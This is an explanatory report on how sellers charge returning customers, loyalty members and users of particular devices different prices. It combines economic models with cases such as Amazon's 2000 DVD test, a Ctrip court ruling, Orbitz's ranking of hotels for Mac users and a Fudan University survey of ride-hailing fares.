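Second-period prices are the same in both cases, so comparing only what existing and new customers pay shows the same $10 premium. The cases differ in the first purchase. With switching costs, sellers lose money on it to win customers they can charge more later, so the later premium partly pays for the low first price.

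The premium persists even with more rivals. Taylor (2003), in *Supplier surfing*, finds that with three or more sellers of identical subscriptions, customers who switch pay less than cost and those who stay pay a premium. Each seller profits from its existing customers but expects no profit from a new one.

Personal service can act as a switching cost too. In a version of Acquisti and Varian's model with many competing sellers, if an item costs the seller $20 and the service adds $10 to the value of a second purchase, new customers pay $15 and returning customers pay $25. The $10 premium equals the value of the service returning customers would lose by leaving, and the seller only breaks even over the two purchases. Acquisti and Varian cite an early estimate by Goolsbee and Chevalier (2003) that Amazon's customers were much less sensitive to price than those of Barnes & Noble's website, possibly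 because Amazon offered more personal services. The difference could also have had other causes, such as the kinds of people who shopped at each site.

In these competitive models, the initial bargain depends on customers choosing their first seller carefully. *Procrastination Markets* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2021) studies customers who keep putting off looking for a better deal. They rarely switch after signing up, so they put little pressure on the price they pay. They also don't try hard to get the best offer at the start, because they wrongly expect to find something better soon. Sellers then have less reason to offer newcomers a bargain, and the later premium no longer serves to recoup one.

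### When loyalty earns a discount

In *Pay to switch or pay to stay*, Shaffer and Zhang (2000) find that when demand for two sellers is symmetric, each always does best by charging the other's customers less. When demand is asymmetric, a seller may do better by charging its own customers less.

In Chen's model, a seller with no supply cost charges its own customers two-thirds of their highest switching cost and its rival's customers one-third of theirs. Suppose seller A's customers have switching costs of up to $15 and seller B's have switching costs of up to $60. A charges its own customers $10 because they are easy to lose. It charges B's customers $20 because those who would switch for a $10 price would probably switch for $20 too. B charges its own customers $40 and A's customers $5.

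Changing tastes can also remove the premium. If people's preferences today are unrelated to their earlier ones, a seller learns nothing useful from a past purchase, and in Fudenberg and Tirole's model both sellers charge *t* in each period. Changing tastes alone don't give a seller a reason to reward loyalty. Shin and Sudhir (2010), in *A Customer Management Dilemma*, combine them with large differences in how much customers are worth. If a few customers account for most of a seller's profit and may leave because their tastes change, a discount to keep them can be more profitable than one to attract new customers.

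The seller also knows from its records who its returning customers are, while a rival may know only that they shop elsewhere. In *Should You Punish or Reward Current Customers?*, an article for managers, Shin and Sudhir still conclude that favouring new customers usually creates the most value.

Another exception is products that people have to try before they know whether they like them. *Customer Recognition in Experience vs. Inspection Good Markets* compares these with products that customers can judge before buying. Sellers may reward repeat purchases when few customers turn out to like the product a lot, but those few like it much more than the rest do. Otherwise, sellers may try to win over competitors' customers.

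### Scores built from purchases

A consumer score condenses many purchases into a single number that sellers use to set prices. Bonatti and Cisternas (2020), in *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination*, model a customer who buys from a series of sellers, each of whom sees the current score. Buying more raises the score, and a higher score means higher prices later. Customers who understand this buy less, and sellers respond by lowering prices on average. If only the sellers can see the score, customers respond less to price, average prices rise and customers are worse off.

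The same kind of foresight reduced the seller's earnings from $130 to $110, but here it is spread over many purchases. Even small cutbacks lower the customer's score, without an outright refusal. A score can fall as well as rise, which matters if people's willingness to pay changes. Fudenberg and Villas-Boas describe a model by Kennan (2001) in which willingness to pay changes gradually, and the price goes up after a purchase and down after a refusal.

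*Behavioral Price Discrimination in the Presence of Switching Costs* (2017) finds that using data on only each customer's latest purchase can significantly affect profits. It also finds that a retailer can profit by selling its customer database to manufacturers, who end up worse off.

### How well the models fit a large marketplace

A large online marketplace has most of the features that Acquisti and Varian expect to make purchase-history pricing attractive. People buy often, the site recognises them, and personalised services cost little per customer. Buying anonymously is difficult because the site needs a payment method and a delivery address. Acquisti and Varian also point out that private coupons let the site commit to a public list price and still vary what people pay.

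How much foresight customers have is harder to judge. They rarely know the pricing rule, so few can tell which purchases to hold back. For a single seller facing such customers, the $130 case is probably more realistic than the $110 one. But customers who suspect a premium may open a new account or wait for a coupon even without knowing the exact rule, which would lower the seller's earnings.

The assumption that a customer values the same item equally each time is reasonable for groceries and taxi rides, but not for durable goods such as fridges. Someone who bought a fridge last month probably doesn't want another at any normal price. So a marketplace has to infer willingness to pay for durable goods from purchases of other things, which is weaker evidence.

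Most of the competitive models also assume that each customer is loyal to one seller or the other. Tulabandhula, Ouksel and Nguyen (2021), in *Price Discrimination in the Presence of Customer Loyalty and Differing Firm Costs*, suppose that sellers can sort customers perfectly, and argue that a firm can reasonably assume someone who doesn't buy from it is loyal to its rival. This is plausible for home broadband, but a new visitor to a marketplace may be a rival's regular, use four apps, or rarely shop online. In a 1999 model by Villas-Boas, sellers recognise only their own past customers and can't tell a rival's customers from people new to the market. When both sellers and customers are patient, the price for new customers falls towards cost, while previous customers still pay well above it.

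New customers can also be expensive to win if they don't stay. Fudenberg and Tirole mention that in 1997 the telephone company AT&T stopped paying people $100 to switch to it, because the customers it attracted tended to switch back and forth.

In these models, the company that keeps the records also sets the price. On many marketplaces, though, independent merchants set list prices while the platform controls coupons, fees and the order of search results. A merchant may see only purchases from its own shop, whereas the platform sees them all, so the platform is better placed to charge returning customers more.

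In the poaching model, competition protects loyal customers only if they see the rival's offer. In the example with *t* = $30 and no supply cost, they pay $20 because they could buy the rival's item for $10. Someone who opens only one app never sees the $10 offer, so the seller has no reason to lower its price in response, and the single-seller model fits that customer better.

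## Membership tiers and VIP customers

A loyalty tier is a rank or paid membership that a seller gives a customer, such as VIP, gold or diamond. Most tiers promise savings, but they also give the seller a list of the customers who buy most often or have paid to stay, whom it has the most reason to charge more. Members sometimes pay more than newcomers, often because the newcomer has a welcome coupon. There is much less evidence that sellers raise prices for customers because they are members.

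### How sellers assign tiers

Sellers assign tiers by how much a customer spends, how often they buy, or whether they pay a fee. The ranks at Trip.com, which trades in China as Ctrip, include silver, gold, platinum, diamond and diamond+. HSBC's *汇丰环球私人银行及卓越理财尊尚 x Trip.com 会员匹配计划*, the terms of a promotion that ran until November 2025, let some of the bank's wealthier Hong Kong customers exchange a silver, gold or platinum rank for a higher one. The higher rank is a sign of wealth even if they have booked very little on the site.

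A tier can change the listed price, the coupons a customer receives, the delivery fee, or the order in which products appear. The order is the hardest for a customer to notice. Peking University's *'Milking Frequent Users'* (2021) reports that the economist Shen Yan compared her ride-hailing trips with her parents' and found that the platforms matched her with more expensive types of car. She thought this was because she was less sensitive to price. Each type of car had its own fare rules, so a platform could treat passengers differently without quoting different fares for the same type.

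Tiers also affect what customers will pay before they reach them. Suppose gold status requires $1,000 of spending in a year and a customer thinks it is worth $40. Once they have spent $800, spending the remaining $200 brings them that $40 benefit, so a rival must be more than 20% cheaper to win those purchases. *On The Limited Cost of Consistency In Points-Based Rewards Programs* (2025) notes that many studies have found this kind of "points pressure", in which working towards a reward changes how people buy. This effect ends when the customer reaches gold, unless there is another tier above it.

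*Reaching for Gold*, a study of frequent-flyer tiers, mentions a theory that these schemes create a conflict of interest on business trips, because the traveller enjoys the benefits while the employer pays the fare. This gives airlines an extra reason to offer status, since a gold member travelling for work may well accept a higher fare than other passengers would.

Finally, members identify themselves whenever they buy. *The Loyalty Trap* (Levine and Nguyen, 2025) reports that McDonald's told investors its customers visit an average of 10.5 times in the year before they join its loyalty programme and 26 times in the year after. Some of that rise probably comes from people joining just as they start to visit more often, so it overstates the programme's effect. Whatever the cause, the company gets a much fuller record of what its regular customers buy.

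### What a membership fee does

A paid membership combines a fixed fee with a lower price per purchase, which economists call a two-part tariff. In the US, Target's Circle 360 costs $99 a year and Uber One costs $9.99 a month. If a $99 membership saves $6 in delivery on every order, it pays for itself on the 17th order of the year.

Once a member has paid the membership fee, it no longer affects their choices, and the next order comes with free delivery. A rival that charges $6 for delivery then has to sell the item for at least $6 less to compete. So the fee works like a switching cost, and the seller can charge members a little more for the items.

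A membership can also benefit both the customer and the seller. For example, a customer might value five deliveries a month at $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2, while each delivery costs the seller $1. The most profitable single price is $6. The customer buys three deliveries, the seller makes a $15 profit, and the customer's surplus is $6.

Now the seller adds a membership that cuts the price of a delivery to $1. A member would order all five, which are worth $30 to them and cost them $5. That leaves a surplus of $25 before the fee, so they will pay up to $19 a month and still keep the same $6 as before. At that fee the seller makes $19 instead of $15, and the extra $4 comes from the two deliveries that the customer did not buy at the old price. At a fee of $17, the seller and the customer are each $2 better off than without the membership.

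The seller can charge a higher membership fee if it makes buying without a membership less attractive. If it raises the price for non-members from $6 to $8, the customer's surplus without a membership falls to $2, and they will accept a fee of up to $23. This customer never pays the $8, but people who order too rarely to join must pay it or go without. The more of these people there are, the more the seller loses by raising the price.

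Levine and Nguyen, both former Federal Trade Commission officials, are more worried about what happens after people join. They describe a general pattern in which companies attract members with generous terms, study the members, and then raise fees or cut benefits. Amazon's Prime membership cost $79 a year in 2014 and $139 in 2025. In 2023 Amazon announced that it would put advertisements in Prime Video, and it sold a more expensive option without them. Costco gave early shopping hours to its higher-paying "Executive" members.

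These changes apply equally to every member of a tier, so they are not personalised prices. They may still be based on the same assumption as a returning-customer premium, that established customers won't leave. The paper gathers examples from many industries but does not measure whether members as a group pay more than they would without the programmes.

### What member prices do to the base price

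The economists John William Hatfield and Scott Duke Kominers argue that loyalty discounts can make everyone pay more, including the people who get them. They summarise their working paper, *A Simple Theory of Vampire Attacks*, in a16z crypto's *Vampire attacks*. In their model, some customers are captive, perhaps because they don't know the alternatives, while others compare prices and switch platforms.

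For example, suppose two platforms each have 50 captive customers, and another 100 people compare prices. Everyone values the item at $100, and supplying it costs nothing. If each platform must charge all its customers the same price, the two keep undercutting each other to win the 100 who compare. Either platform could ignore those people and earn $5,000 by charging its captive customers $100, and competition keeps its average earnings at that level. Together, the platforms therefore earn $10,000 from 200 customers, an average of $50 per customer. Captive customers pay about $55 on average, while those who compare prices pay about $45 because they always take the lower price.

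Now each platform signs up 50 price-comparing customers as members and charges them $50, while its captive customers pay $100. The rival can't identify these members, so to win them it would have to cut its ordinary price below $50 for everyone. It would gain about $2,500 from the 50 new customers but lose about $2,500 on its own captive ones, so it keeps its price at $100. Members now pay $50 instead of $45, and captive customers pay $100 instead of $55.

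| | Captive customers pay | Customers who compare pay |
|---|---|---|
| One price per platform | about $55 | about $45 |
| Member discounts, rivals can't identify members | $100 | $50 |
| Member discounts, rivals can identify members | $100 | close to cost |

The last row shows the "vampire attack" of the title, in which a platform reads its competitor's customer records and makes those customers a separate offer. Competition then lowers the price those customers pay, but in this example the captive customers get no benefit.

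Nichifor and Kominers (2024), in *Loyalty programs may limit competition*, propose letting customers prove their status to other sellers, as some airlines already do with "status matches". They suggest that shared blockchain records could make this easier. Kominers is a research partner at a16z crypto, which invests in blockchain companies. This is a reason for caution about the remedy, but it doesn't affect the model's arithmetic.

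The model fits supermarkets less well, because they commonly let anyone join free of charge, so a shopper who never visits another shop can still get the member price. In November 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published a review of about 50,000 grocery products with a loyalty price. The CMA's *Loyalty pricing in the groceries sector* (2024) reports that members can almost always make a genuine saving on the usual price. Decision Marketing's *CMA clears grocers of loyalty pricing and data abuse* reports that this was true of 92% of the products, and that in most cases non-members paid no more during a promotion than at other times. However, the CMA's *Loyalty pricing* (2024) reports that 55% of shoppers surveyed for the review thought supermarkets generally raised the non-member price during such promotions.

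The review found that a very small number of offers had a pattern which could mean the supermarket had inflated the "usual" price, and that some products were cheaper at other supermarkets even without a card, as Which?'s *Supermarkets urged to widen access to cheaper loyalty prices* reports. The CMA compared each member price with the same shop's usual price. This can reveal fake discounts, but not whether the usual price would be lower without a loyalty scheme, which is the effect Hatfield and Kominers describe.

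Research on Italian petrol stations comes closer to testing it. Rossi and Chintagunta studied the loyalty programmes of two chains, Eni and Q8, and Chicago Booth's *When Loyalty Programs Are Bad for Consumers* summarises their results. Both chains raised prices in the later stages of their programmes, when customers presumably had more to lose by leaving. Competing stations within a five-minute drive then raised theirs by 0.3 to 0.5 euro cents per litre. This adds only 15 to 25 cents to the price of a 50-litre tank, but drivers outside the programmes had to pay it too.

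*Are Loyalty-Rewarding Pricing Schemes Anti-Competitive?* reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that loyalty schemes are a way to take customers from rivals, and that they lower the average price people pay. The disagreement is largely about whether sellers use discounts to win new customers or to keep existing ones. The same scheme could win new customers when it starts and keep them later, which would fit the Italian pattern.

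A reward scheme may not benefit the seller that runs it. Li and Viard (2017), in *Profitability of Frequency Reward Programs*, consider a monopolist that charges less to customers who hold a credit from an earlier purchase, as in "buy one, get one free". They show that a constant price in the middle earns more, however much the customers differ, although a reward programme can do better under special conditions. Ke et al. (2026), in *Searching for Rewards*, find that rewards work differently from price discounts, by making past customers more likely to check that seller first in a later search.

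### A member who pays more than a newcomer

A member can pay more than a new customer even if the seller never raises a price for members. Suppose an item has a list price of $60 and delivery costs $6. New customers get a $20 welcome coupon, and customers who haven't bought for three months get $12 off. Gold members, who earn their rank by spending, get 5% off and free delivery. A paid membership costs $99 a year and gives 10% off and free delivery. If a paying member orders the item 24 times a year, the fee adds $4.13 to each order. The total per order is then $46 for a new customer, $54 for a returning one, $57 for a Gold member and $58.13 for the paying member.

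| Customer | Discount | Delivery | Share of fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | $20 | $6 | none | $46.00 |
| Returning after three months | $12 | $6 | none | $54.00 |
| Gold member | $3 | free | none | $57.00 |
| Paying member | $6 | free | $4.13 | $58.13 |
| Regular customer without a tier | none | $6 | none | $66.00 |

Including the membership fee, the member pays $12.13 more than the newcomer for this order. Their checkout pages would show $54 against $46, because the fee does not appear there.

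The paying member spends less over a longer period. The welcome coupon works only once, so a newcomer who keeps ordering without joining pays $66 for each later order. After nine orders the newcomer has paid $574 and the member $585, including the whole fee. From the tenth order onwards the member has paid less in total. Although the membership looks like a bad deal on the day of the newcomer's first order, it is worth having for someone who orders 24 times a year.

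A customer who buys only once every three months and gets the $12 coupon each time pays $54 indefinitely. A gold member keeps paying $3 more, because the coupon rule excludes frequent buyers. This is a returning-customer premium, even though every customer sees the same list price and the member gets an official discount.

Starbucks reportedly does something similar. According to a Moneywise article on a Washington Post column, the company uses a tool called Deep Brew to "identify and incentivize" particular groups of its rewards members, and frequent customers may get fewer deals because the system treats them as willing to pay full price. The quoted words come from the company's 2024 earnings call, so the targeting itself is not in doubt, but they don't show how the offers differ or what regular customers end up paying.

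### Telling the explanations apart

A member may see a higher price than someone else for several reasons, and travel platforms point to how they source rooms. Xinmin (2024) explains that some of the hotel rooms they list come from agents who bought them at different prices, and that the platforms show the cheapest first. When the cheapest agent's rooms sell out, only more expensive ones remain, so someone who searches a few seconds later may see a higher price for the same room.

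| Possible reason for the gap | What repeated checks should find |
|---|---|
| The seller charges members more | Member accounts keep getting the higher price, even after the testers swap phones |
| The newcomer has a welcome discount | The gap closes after the newcomer's first order, and old accounts without a tier also get the higher price |
| The seller is testing prices at random | Members and non-members get the higher price about equally often |
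| The app has the wrong location for one person | The gap disappears when both phones use the same address |
| The cheapest stock has sold out | The later search gives the higher price, whichever account goes first |

A single pair of screenshots fits all five, and most public complaints rest on little more than that.

### Amazon's DVD prices in 2000

Amazon had no paid membership in 2000, but customers suspected it of charging people according to what it knew about them. In the spring it sold the Diamond Rio, an MP3 player listed at $233.95, to some people for $50 less, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon Pays a Price for Marketing Test*. CNNfn's *Amazon pricing flap* (2000) reports that it varied the prices of 68 DVDs between 31 August and 5 September. A customer named Harter compared prices on the computer where he used his Amazon account with prices on one Amazon had never encountered,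 and found differences of more than $10.

ABC News' *Amazon Error May End 'Dynamic Pricing'* (2000) reports the allegation that Amazon's prices depended on where people lived and how much they had bought before. Amazon (2000) insisted that the test was random and meant to measure how much lower prices raised sales, and called it a mistake. Jeff Bezos told CBS News that the company had not planned to tell customers about the test. KDnuggets (2000) reports that Amazon refunded 6,896 people an average of $3.10 each, which comes to about $21,400.

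The reported prices fit Amazon's account that it offered random discounts of 20% to 40%. Computerworld's *Customers balk at variable DVD pricing* describes a *Planet of the Apes* set with an original price of $99.98 that cost $64.99 in one browser and, seconds later, $74.99 in another, which are discounts of 35% and 25%.

They don't rule out the allegation, though. A seller that gave loyal customers 25% off and strangers 35% off would have produced the same two prices. Harter's comparison has the same weakness, because two computers would often show different prices under either explanation. Telling the explanations apart would have required checking, across many titles and customers, whether known accounts got the smaller discount more often than unknown ones, and only Amazon had those records. Amazon did charge different people different prices for the same DVD at the same time without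 telling them. Its explanation is the most likely one, but no outsider confirmed it.

### Ms Hu's hotel room

Ms Hu, a Ctrip diamond member, paid 2,889 yuan for a hotel stay that the hotel invoiced at 1,377.63 yuan, according to a teaching case from Zhejiang Wanli University. Ctrip had advertised hotel discounts starting at 15% for diamond members.

A court in Shaoxing ruled for her in July 2021, and according to Caixin the appeal court upheld an award of 6,045.48 yuan. That is exactly four times the 1,511.37 yuan gap between the two prices, which matches a refund of the gap plus triple compensation. The appeal court found that Ctrip had committed fraud by not disclosing the third-party agent, and it criticised the company for allowing price gouging on its platform.

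The ruling established that a top-tier Ctrip customer badly overpaid and that the platform had misled her. Neither finding depends on what anyone else paid, because the courts could compare her 2,889 yuan with the hotel's invoice and had the promise of a discount. Showing that Ctrip charged her more because she was a diamond member would have required comparing her price with the one a new customer saw for the same room at the same moment. Caixin's report mentions no such comparison.

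The reported ground of the judgment in Ms Hu's case was concealment of the seller, but many accounts go further. The OECD's *Ctrip Penalized for AI-Driven Price Discrimination Against Loyal Customer* (2021), an entry in a database of AI incidents with a summary labelled as AI-generated, describes the app as using big data analytics to overcharge a loyal customer. Anyone who counts proven cases of price discrimination from databases like this one will include hers.

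### Delivery fees and a gold account

The December 2020 complaint about Meituan's delivery fees also came from a paying member, a blogger who found after joining that his account showed higher fees than one without a membership. Meituan said that the difference had nothing to do with membership and that the app had estimated the fee from an out-of-date location.

This explanation is plausible, because delivery fees depend on distance and apps store old positions. But a wrong position should make the fee too low about as often as too high, and it should also affect non-members. The blogger could have tested the explanation by setting both phones to the same address and comparing the final fee at checkout, then paying for a membership on the other account and comparing again. Only his observation and the company's denial became public, which is too little evidence to decide between them.

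In January 2024, a reporter for China's Legal Daily used two accounts, without coupons, to search a travel app for the same room type at a resort in Sanya on the same dates. Chongqing Evening News' *APP订酒店遭遇大数据杀熟* (2024) reports that the gold member's account showed 2,910 yuan a night, about 8% more than the 2,699 yuan shown on the ordinary member's account.

Customer service said that the platform gave newly registered users a discount and displayed the price after the discount. Customers could not check this because the bill listed only the total. If it is true, an old account with no tier would also have seen 2,910 yuan, and gold status saved its owner nothing on that room. The reporter could have tested this with a third account. An agent's cheaper rooms could also have sold out between the two searches. The test shows only that a gold account can see a higher price than an ordinary one.

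### How common it is

Whether a welcome discount counts as price discrimination depends on the definition. In January 2026 Chinese regulators banned platforms from using big data to discriminate on price, a practice that Cheng (2026), in *Regulators clamp down on platform misdeeds*, describes as charging frequent or repeat users more than new customers. Taken literally, this would cover any shop that offers money off a first order, which is a common offer. Shen (2021) uses a narrower definition that excludes price differences due to costs or legitimate marketing.

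Chinese consumers seem to have the wider meaning in mind. In a survey by the Beijing Consumers Association, which Chongqing Evening News also reports, 61.21% of respondents said that the practice mainly takes the form of different discounts for different users. Fewer chose prices that rise after repeated viewing (45.76%) or different prices for different users at the same time (36.92%). The survey measured what people think the practice looks like, not how often it happens. A Beijing consumer data institute sorted online complaints into eight types, only one of which was higher prices for old users than for new ones. Others included pre-ticked products and coupons that vanish when the customer wants to buy. Counting every complaint made under this name would therefore exaggerate how often loyal customers pay more.

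The public cases don't reliably show how often sellers use the narrower practice of charging people a lasting premium because they are members. Li and Philipsen (2023), in *人工智能驱动下算法价格歧视的反垄断规制*, note that Chinese antitrust authorities and courts had not yet ruled on the substance of any complaint about price discrimination in digital markets. They also cite experimental work by Andreas Leibbrandt, which found that sellers often avoid personalised prices because they fear damaging their reputation. Secretly charging VIPs more would be especially risky for a company's reputation, since these are the customers it least wants to lose.

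The lack of proven cases is weak evidence that sellers rarely charge loyal customers more, because customers seldom see each other's prices and a seller can create the difference through coupons alone. British insurers did charge loyal customers more at renewal, and a regulator could examine their records. Shen recommends a similar audit of online platforms' algorithms. The auditors would need to compare the final amounts that members, newcomers and long-standing customers without a tier paid for the same item at about the same time, over enough orders for welcome discounts to run out.

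## Different prices on different devices

A device-based price depends on the phone, computer, browser or app a customer uses. A seller can set one on the customer's first visit, whereas a returning-customer premium requires a purchase history. A customer's device is also hard to fake, since hardly anyone would buy a different phone to save a few dollars on a taxi. It is much less certain that sellers set prices this way. The best-documented case concerns the order of search results, and the allegations about prices rest on tests that were small or loosely described.

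### What a phone reveals about its owner

When a browser requests a page, it sends a line of text that names the browser and the operating system. A website can therefore tell a Mac from a Windows PC, or an iPhone from an Android phone. An installed app can also read the battery level and the exact model, so it can tell this year's most expensive phone from a cheap five-year-old one.

An expensive device suggests a high income, but the best measurement of how strongly is now ten years old. Bertrand and Kamenica (2020), in *Coming apart?*, used a yearly survey of the products and brands American households own or use. They took 5,810 people, half from the top quarter of household income and half from the bottom quarter, and calculated how often a single answer would correctly predict a person's income group. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In 2016, knowing whether the person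 owned an iPhone gave the right answer 69.8% of the time. No other brand did as well in any year since the data began in 1992.

That figure implies that iPhone ownership was about 40 percentage points higher in the rich group. If 65% of the rich and 25% of the poor owned one, guessing "rich" for every owner and "poor" for everyone else would be correct for 65% of the rich and 75% of the poor, an average of 70%. Not owning an Android phone was a weaker sign of wealth, at 58.9%, partly because the people without one include those with no smartphone.

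A seller can't expect to guess this accurately, because the comparison leaves out the middle half of households, who also buy taxi rides and hotel rooms and are harder to sort.

The link between device and income also varies with time and place. In 2004, the same survey's best signs of a high income included owning a Dell computer or one running Windows XP, but both soon became common. In China, the research agency MobData found that iPhone users generally had less education and fewer valuable assets than users of brands such as Huawei, and that most earned under 3,000 yuan a month, according to the South China Morning Post's *Research highlights class divide between ‘poor’ Apple iPhone and ‘rich’ Huawei users*. If MobData was right, a seller in China that charged iPhone users more would have charged the poorer group more.

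Income is only an indirect guide to willingness to pay, and a seller with good sales records can do without it by checking whether iPhone owners keep buying when the price rises. Spending figures are not enough to show this. *Mac Users May See Pricier Options on Orbitz* (Brown, 2012) quotes a Forrester Research estimate that iPhone and iPad users spent 17% more on mobile purchases than everyone else. They may have bought more things, or better things, without being more willing to pay extra for the same thing.

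A nearly empty battery would indicate urgency rather than wealth, because someone whose phone is about to die has little time to compare fares. Leiden University's *Phone nearly empty?* mentions an allegation that Uber charges more in this situation, but reports no test of it. The article covers Kimia Heidary's doctoral research. She also points out that people who use the price comparison tool Google Shopping may be bargain hunters. A shop that can see such a visit learns something about price sensitivity that the make of the phone would not reveal.

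### A ride that costs more on an iPhone

Suppose a ride costs the seller $10 to supply, and every rider values it at either $30 or $20. Half the riders have iPhones and half have Android phones. Riders who value it at $30 make up 60% of iPhone owners and 30% of Android owners, or 45% of all riders.

If the seller has to charge everyone the same price, it charges $20, which earns it $10 from every rider. At $30 it would earn $20 from 45% of riders, an average of only $9 per rider. If it can set a separate price for each type of phone, it charges iPhone users $30, because 60% of them would pay that and it would earn an average of 60% × $20 = $12. It still charges Android users $20, because only 30% of them would pay $30, for an average of 30% × $20 = $6.

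| Average per rider | $20 for everyone | $30 on iPhones, $20 on Android |
|---|---|---|
| Share of iPhone owners who ride | 100% | 60% |
| Share of Android owners who ride | 100% | 100% |
| Profit | $10.00 | $11.00 |
| Consumer surplus | $4.50 | $1.50 |
| Total surplus | $14.50 | $12.50 |

Total surplus, which is profit plus consumer surplus, falls by $2 because 40% of iPhone owners, or a fifth of all riders, stop riding although the ride was worth $10 more to each of them than it cost to supply. These riders lose nothing, since they were paying exactly what the ride was worth to them. The whole $3 loss to consumers falls on the high-value iPhone owners, who now pay $10 more each. High-value Android owners are willing to pay just as much but still get the lower price because of their phone.

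Device-based pricing earns the seller more if more than half of iPhone owners are high-value riders, so the device can be a weak signal. If the share were 52%, the seller would earn 20 cents more per rider on average, and 48% of iPhone owners would stop riding. A real seller might well decide the gain wasn't worth it, because some of those people would switch to a competitor for good.

Riders can also avoid the higher price by signing in on a friend's Android phone. If more than a third of the high-value iPhone owners did this, the seller would earn more by going back to $20 for everyone. But the people most likely to borrow a phone are those who would not ride at $30, and their bookings are pure gain for the seller. If no one else borrowed phones, the trick would work like a coupon that customers have to make an effort to find.

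Friends can also compare screens side by side, which they can't do with purchase histories. This probably explains why so many accusations of personalised pricing are about phones.

### Orbitz and the Mac users

In 2012 the American travel site Orbitz found that Mac users spent $20 to $30 more per night on hotels than PC users, when the site's average booking was around $100 a night. Mac users were also 40% more likely to book a four- or five-star hotel, and they tended to choose more expensive rooms than PC users at the same hotel. Orbitz began experimenting with showing the two groups different hotels, according to a Wall Street Journal story. Fox News' *Mac users steered to pricier hotels on Orbitz* (2015) reproduces the opening of that story.

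The Journal also ran its own searches. In several big cities, Macs and PCs got the same results. In others, such as Miami Beach, the first page on the Mac included expensive boutique hotels where the PC showed cheaper ones. Overall, hotels on the Mac's first page were about 11% more expensive, according to Justia Verdict's *The Orbitz Controversy* (2012).

Orbitz said that it never showed the same room to different people at different prices. Its chief executive, Barney Harford, told ABC News that the idea of charging customers more based on their type of computer was "nonsense". The Journal's findings are consistent with this. Orbitz practiced price steering, which a customer could undo by sorting the results by price. Anyone who suspects steering can look up the same room for the same dates on both types of computer. If the price matches and only the room's place in the list differs, the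 site is steering.

The order still matters because most customers book hotels near the top of the list. Justia Verdict quotes company figures that 90% of customers booked from the first page of about 25 hotels, half booked one of the top five, and a quarter booked the top hotel. A Mac user who chose at random from a first page that was 11% more expensive would spend, on average, about $11 more on a $100 room. That is less than the gap Orbitz had already observed, so the new ranking could have fairly reflected what Mac users liked. But once the site shows them more expensive hotels first, they will book more expensive hotels partly because of the ranking, and later data will seem to confirm that they prefer expensive hotels.

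Device-based pricing can also favor Apple users. The 2014 Northeastern University audit found a travel site that offered some hotel rooms more cheaply to people browsing on iPhones.

### Other reasons two phones can show two prices

When two phones show different prices for the same item, the make of phone is one of several possible explanations, and the others are each fairly easy to test.

Apple takes up to 30% of many purchases made inside iPhone apps. A seller that wants to keep $10 after a 30% commission has to charge $14.29. Passing on this difference in cost is not price discrimination. If the commission explains the higher price, the extra charge should disappear when the seller's website is opened in the same iPhone's browser, where the commission normally doesn't apply. Google also takes a commission on app sales, so the price gap between an iPhone app and an Android app should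 be smaller than the gap between either app and the website.

Apple's commissions can't explain the disputes about taxi fares, because Apple charges them on digital purchases, such as subscriptions and extra lives in games, and not on rides or hotel rooms. Business Today's *What's going on here?* (2024) describes a LinkedIn post in India that raised the argument anyway.

Shops often offer app-only discounts because people who have installed the app are easier to reach again. Someone who compares the app on a phone with the website on a laptop will then see two prices. The discount depends on using the app, so the phone's browser should show the same price as the laptop.

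**Random price tests.** Two phones can show different prices because they fall into different groups of an experiment like the one on Instacart. Testers can rule this out by using many accounts. Suppose they make ten comparisons, each with a fresh pair of accounts, and the iPhone gets the higher price every time. If chance alone decided which phone got the higher price, that would happen in about one of every thousand sets of ten comparisons.

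Ride-hailing fares on an iPhone and an Android phone can differ because fares move with demand and two people rarely press the button at the same instant. Their phones may also place them on different sides of the road. A second iPhone can be added as a check. If the fares on two iPhones held side by side differ as much as those on an iPhone and an Android phone, the make of phone is not the cause. Typing the same pick-up address into every phone removes the location difference.

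Finally, a price difference between two phones may come from their owners' accounts, which have different histories, ranks and coupons. To check, testers have to sign in to each account on the other phone and compare the prices again, which most published comparisons don't do. If the higher price moves with the account, the seller is responding to something it knows about the customer, but if it stays with the phone, there is a strong case that the price is based on the device.

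### The Fudan survey of Chinese ride-hailing

In the largest of these studies, in 2020, Sun Jinyun, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, sent more than 20 MBA students to take taxis and ride-hailing trips in Shanghai, Beijing, Shenzhen, Chengdu and Chongqing. They used the main platforms, including Didi, Meituan and Gaode, for rides of different lengths at different times of day. Fudan University's *Is Ride-hailing Apps really the Better Idea?* reports 836 samples, 98.2% of them valid. Tan and Wen (2021) put the cost at 50,000 yuan, or about 60 yuan per sample.

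The students found that iPhone owners were more likely to get a car from one of the more expensive classes. Among owners of other brands, those with more expensive phones were also more likely to get one. Didi's discounts averaged 2.07 yuan for iPhone owners and 4.12 yuan for the others, according to Wu, in *Researchers took over 800 trips using Chinese ride-hailing apps*. The gap is roughly 3% of a 60-yuan ride.

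Wu sums this up as iPhone users being charged more for their trips. The figures are about discounts and types of car, though, and neither shows that Didi set a higher fare for the same ride in the same class. A smaller discount does mean that the passenger pays more. A more expensive car is a different product, so offering it more readily to some passengers is closer to what Orbitz did. Passengers' choices also matter, because someone who requests several classes at once has agreed in advance to pay for whichever car accepts.

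The number of rides makes the survey look more precise than it is. If the students used their own phones and accounts, the 836 samples come from little more than 20 customers, each with their own history of coupons and car choices. If a few of the iPhone owners were regular Didi users and several of the others had just signed up, new-customer coupons could produce the whole difference in discounts. An algorithm that did not use phone type could also send iPhone owners nicer cars because they had chosen nicer cars before. Shen Yan's comparison with her parents' rides has the same ambiguity. Asking each student to take half their rides on a borrowed phone of another brand would have done much to resolve it in the survey.

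Accounts of the survey also differ on its main result. The university's summary reports that the platforms had no advantage over taxis hailed in the street on price or waiting time, while Wu reports that they had become cheaper. Wu's article and Tan and Wen's both include the phone findings, but the university's short summary doesn't.

Tan, a commentator, assumes that the platforms deliberately favoured expensive phones as a sign of income, and objects that a phone is a poor guide to what its owner can afford. MobData's figures support this objection and make it a little less likely that a platform with good data on Chinese customers would have relied on such a rule.

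### The dispute over Ola and Uber in India

In December 2024 Niraali Parekh, who runs an Indian design company, wrote on LinkedIn that a colleague had requested the same Uber ride on two phones at once. The Android phone showed 290.79 rupees and the iPhone 342.47, almost 18% more. Parekh called this a calculated strategy based on seeing iPhone users as premium customers. Uber replied that the pick-up point, drop-off point and estimated time of arrival differed between the two requests, and that it doesn't personalise prices by phone manufacturer.

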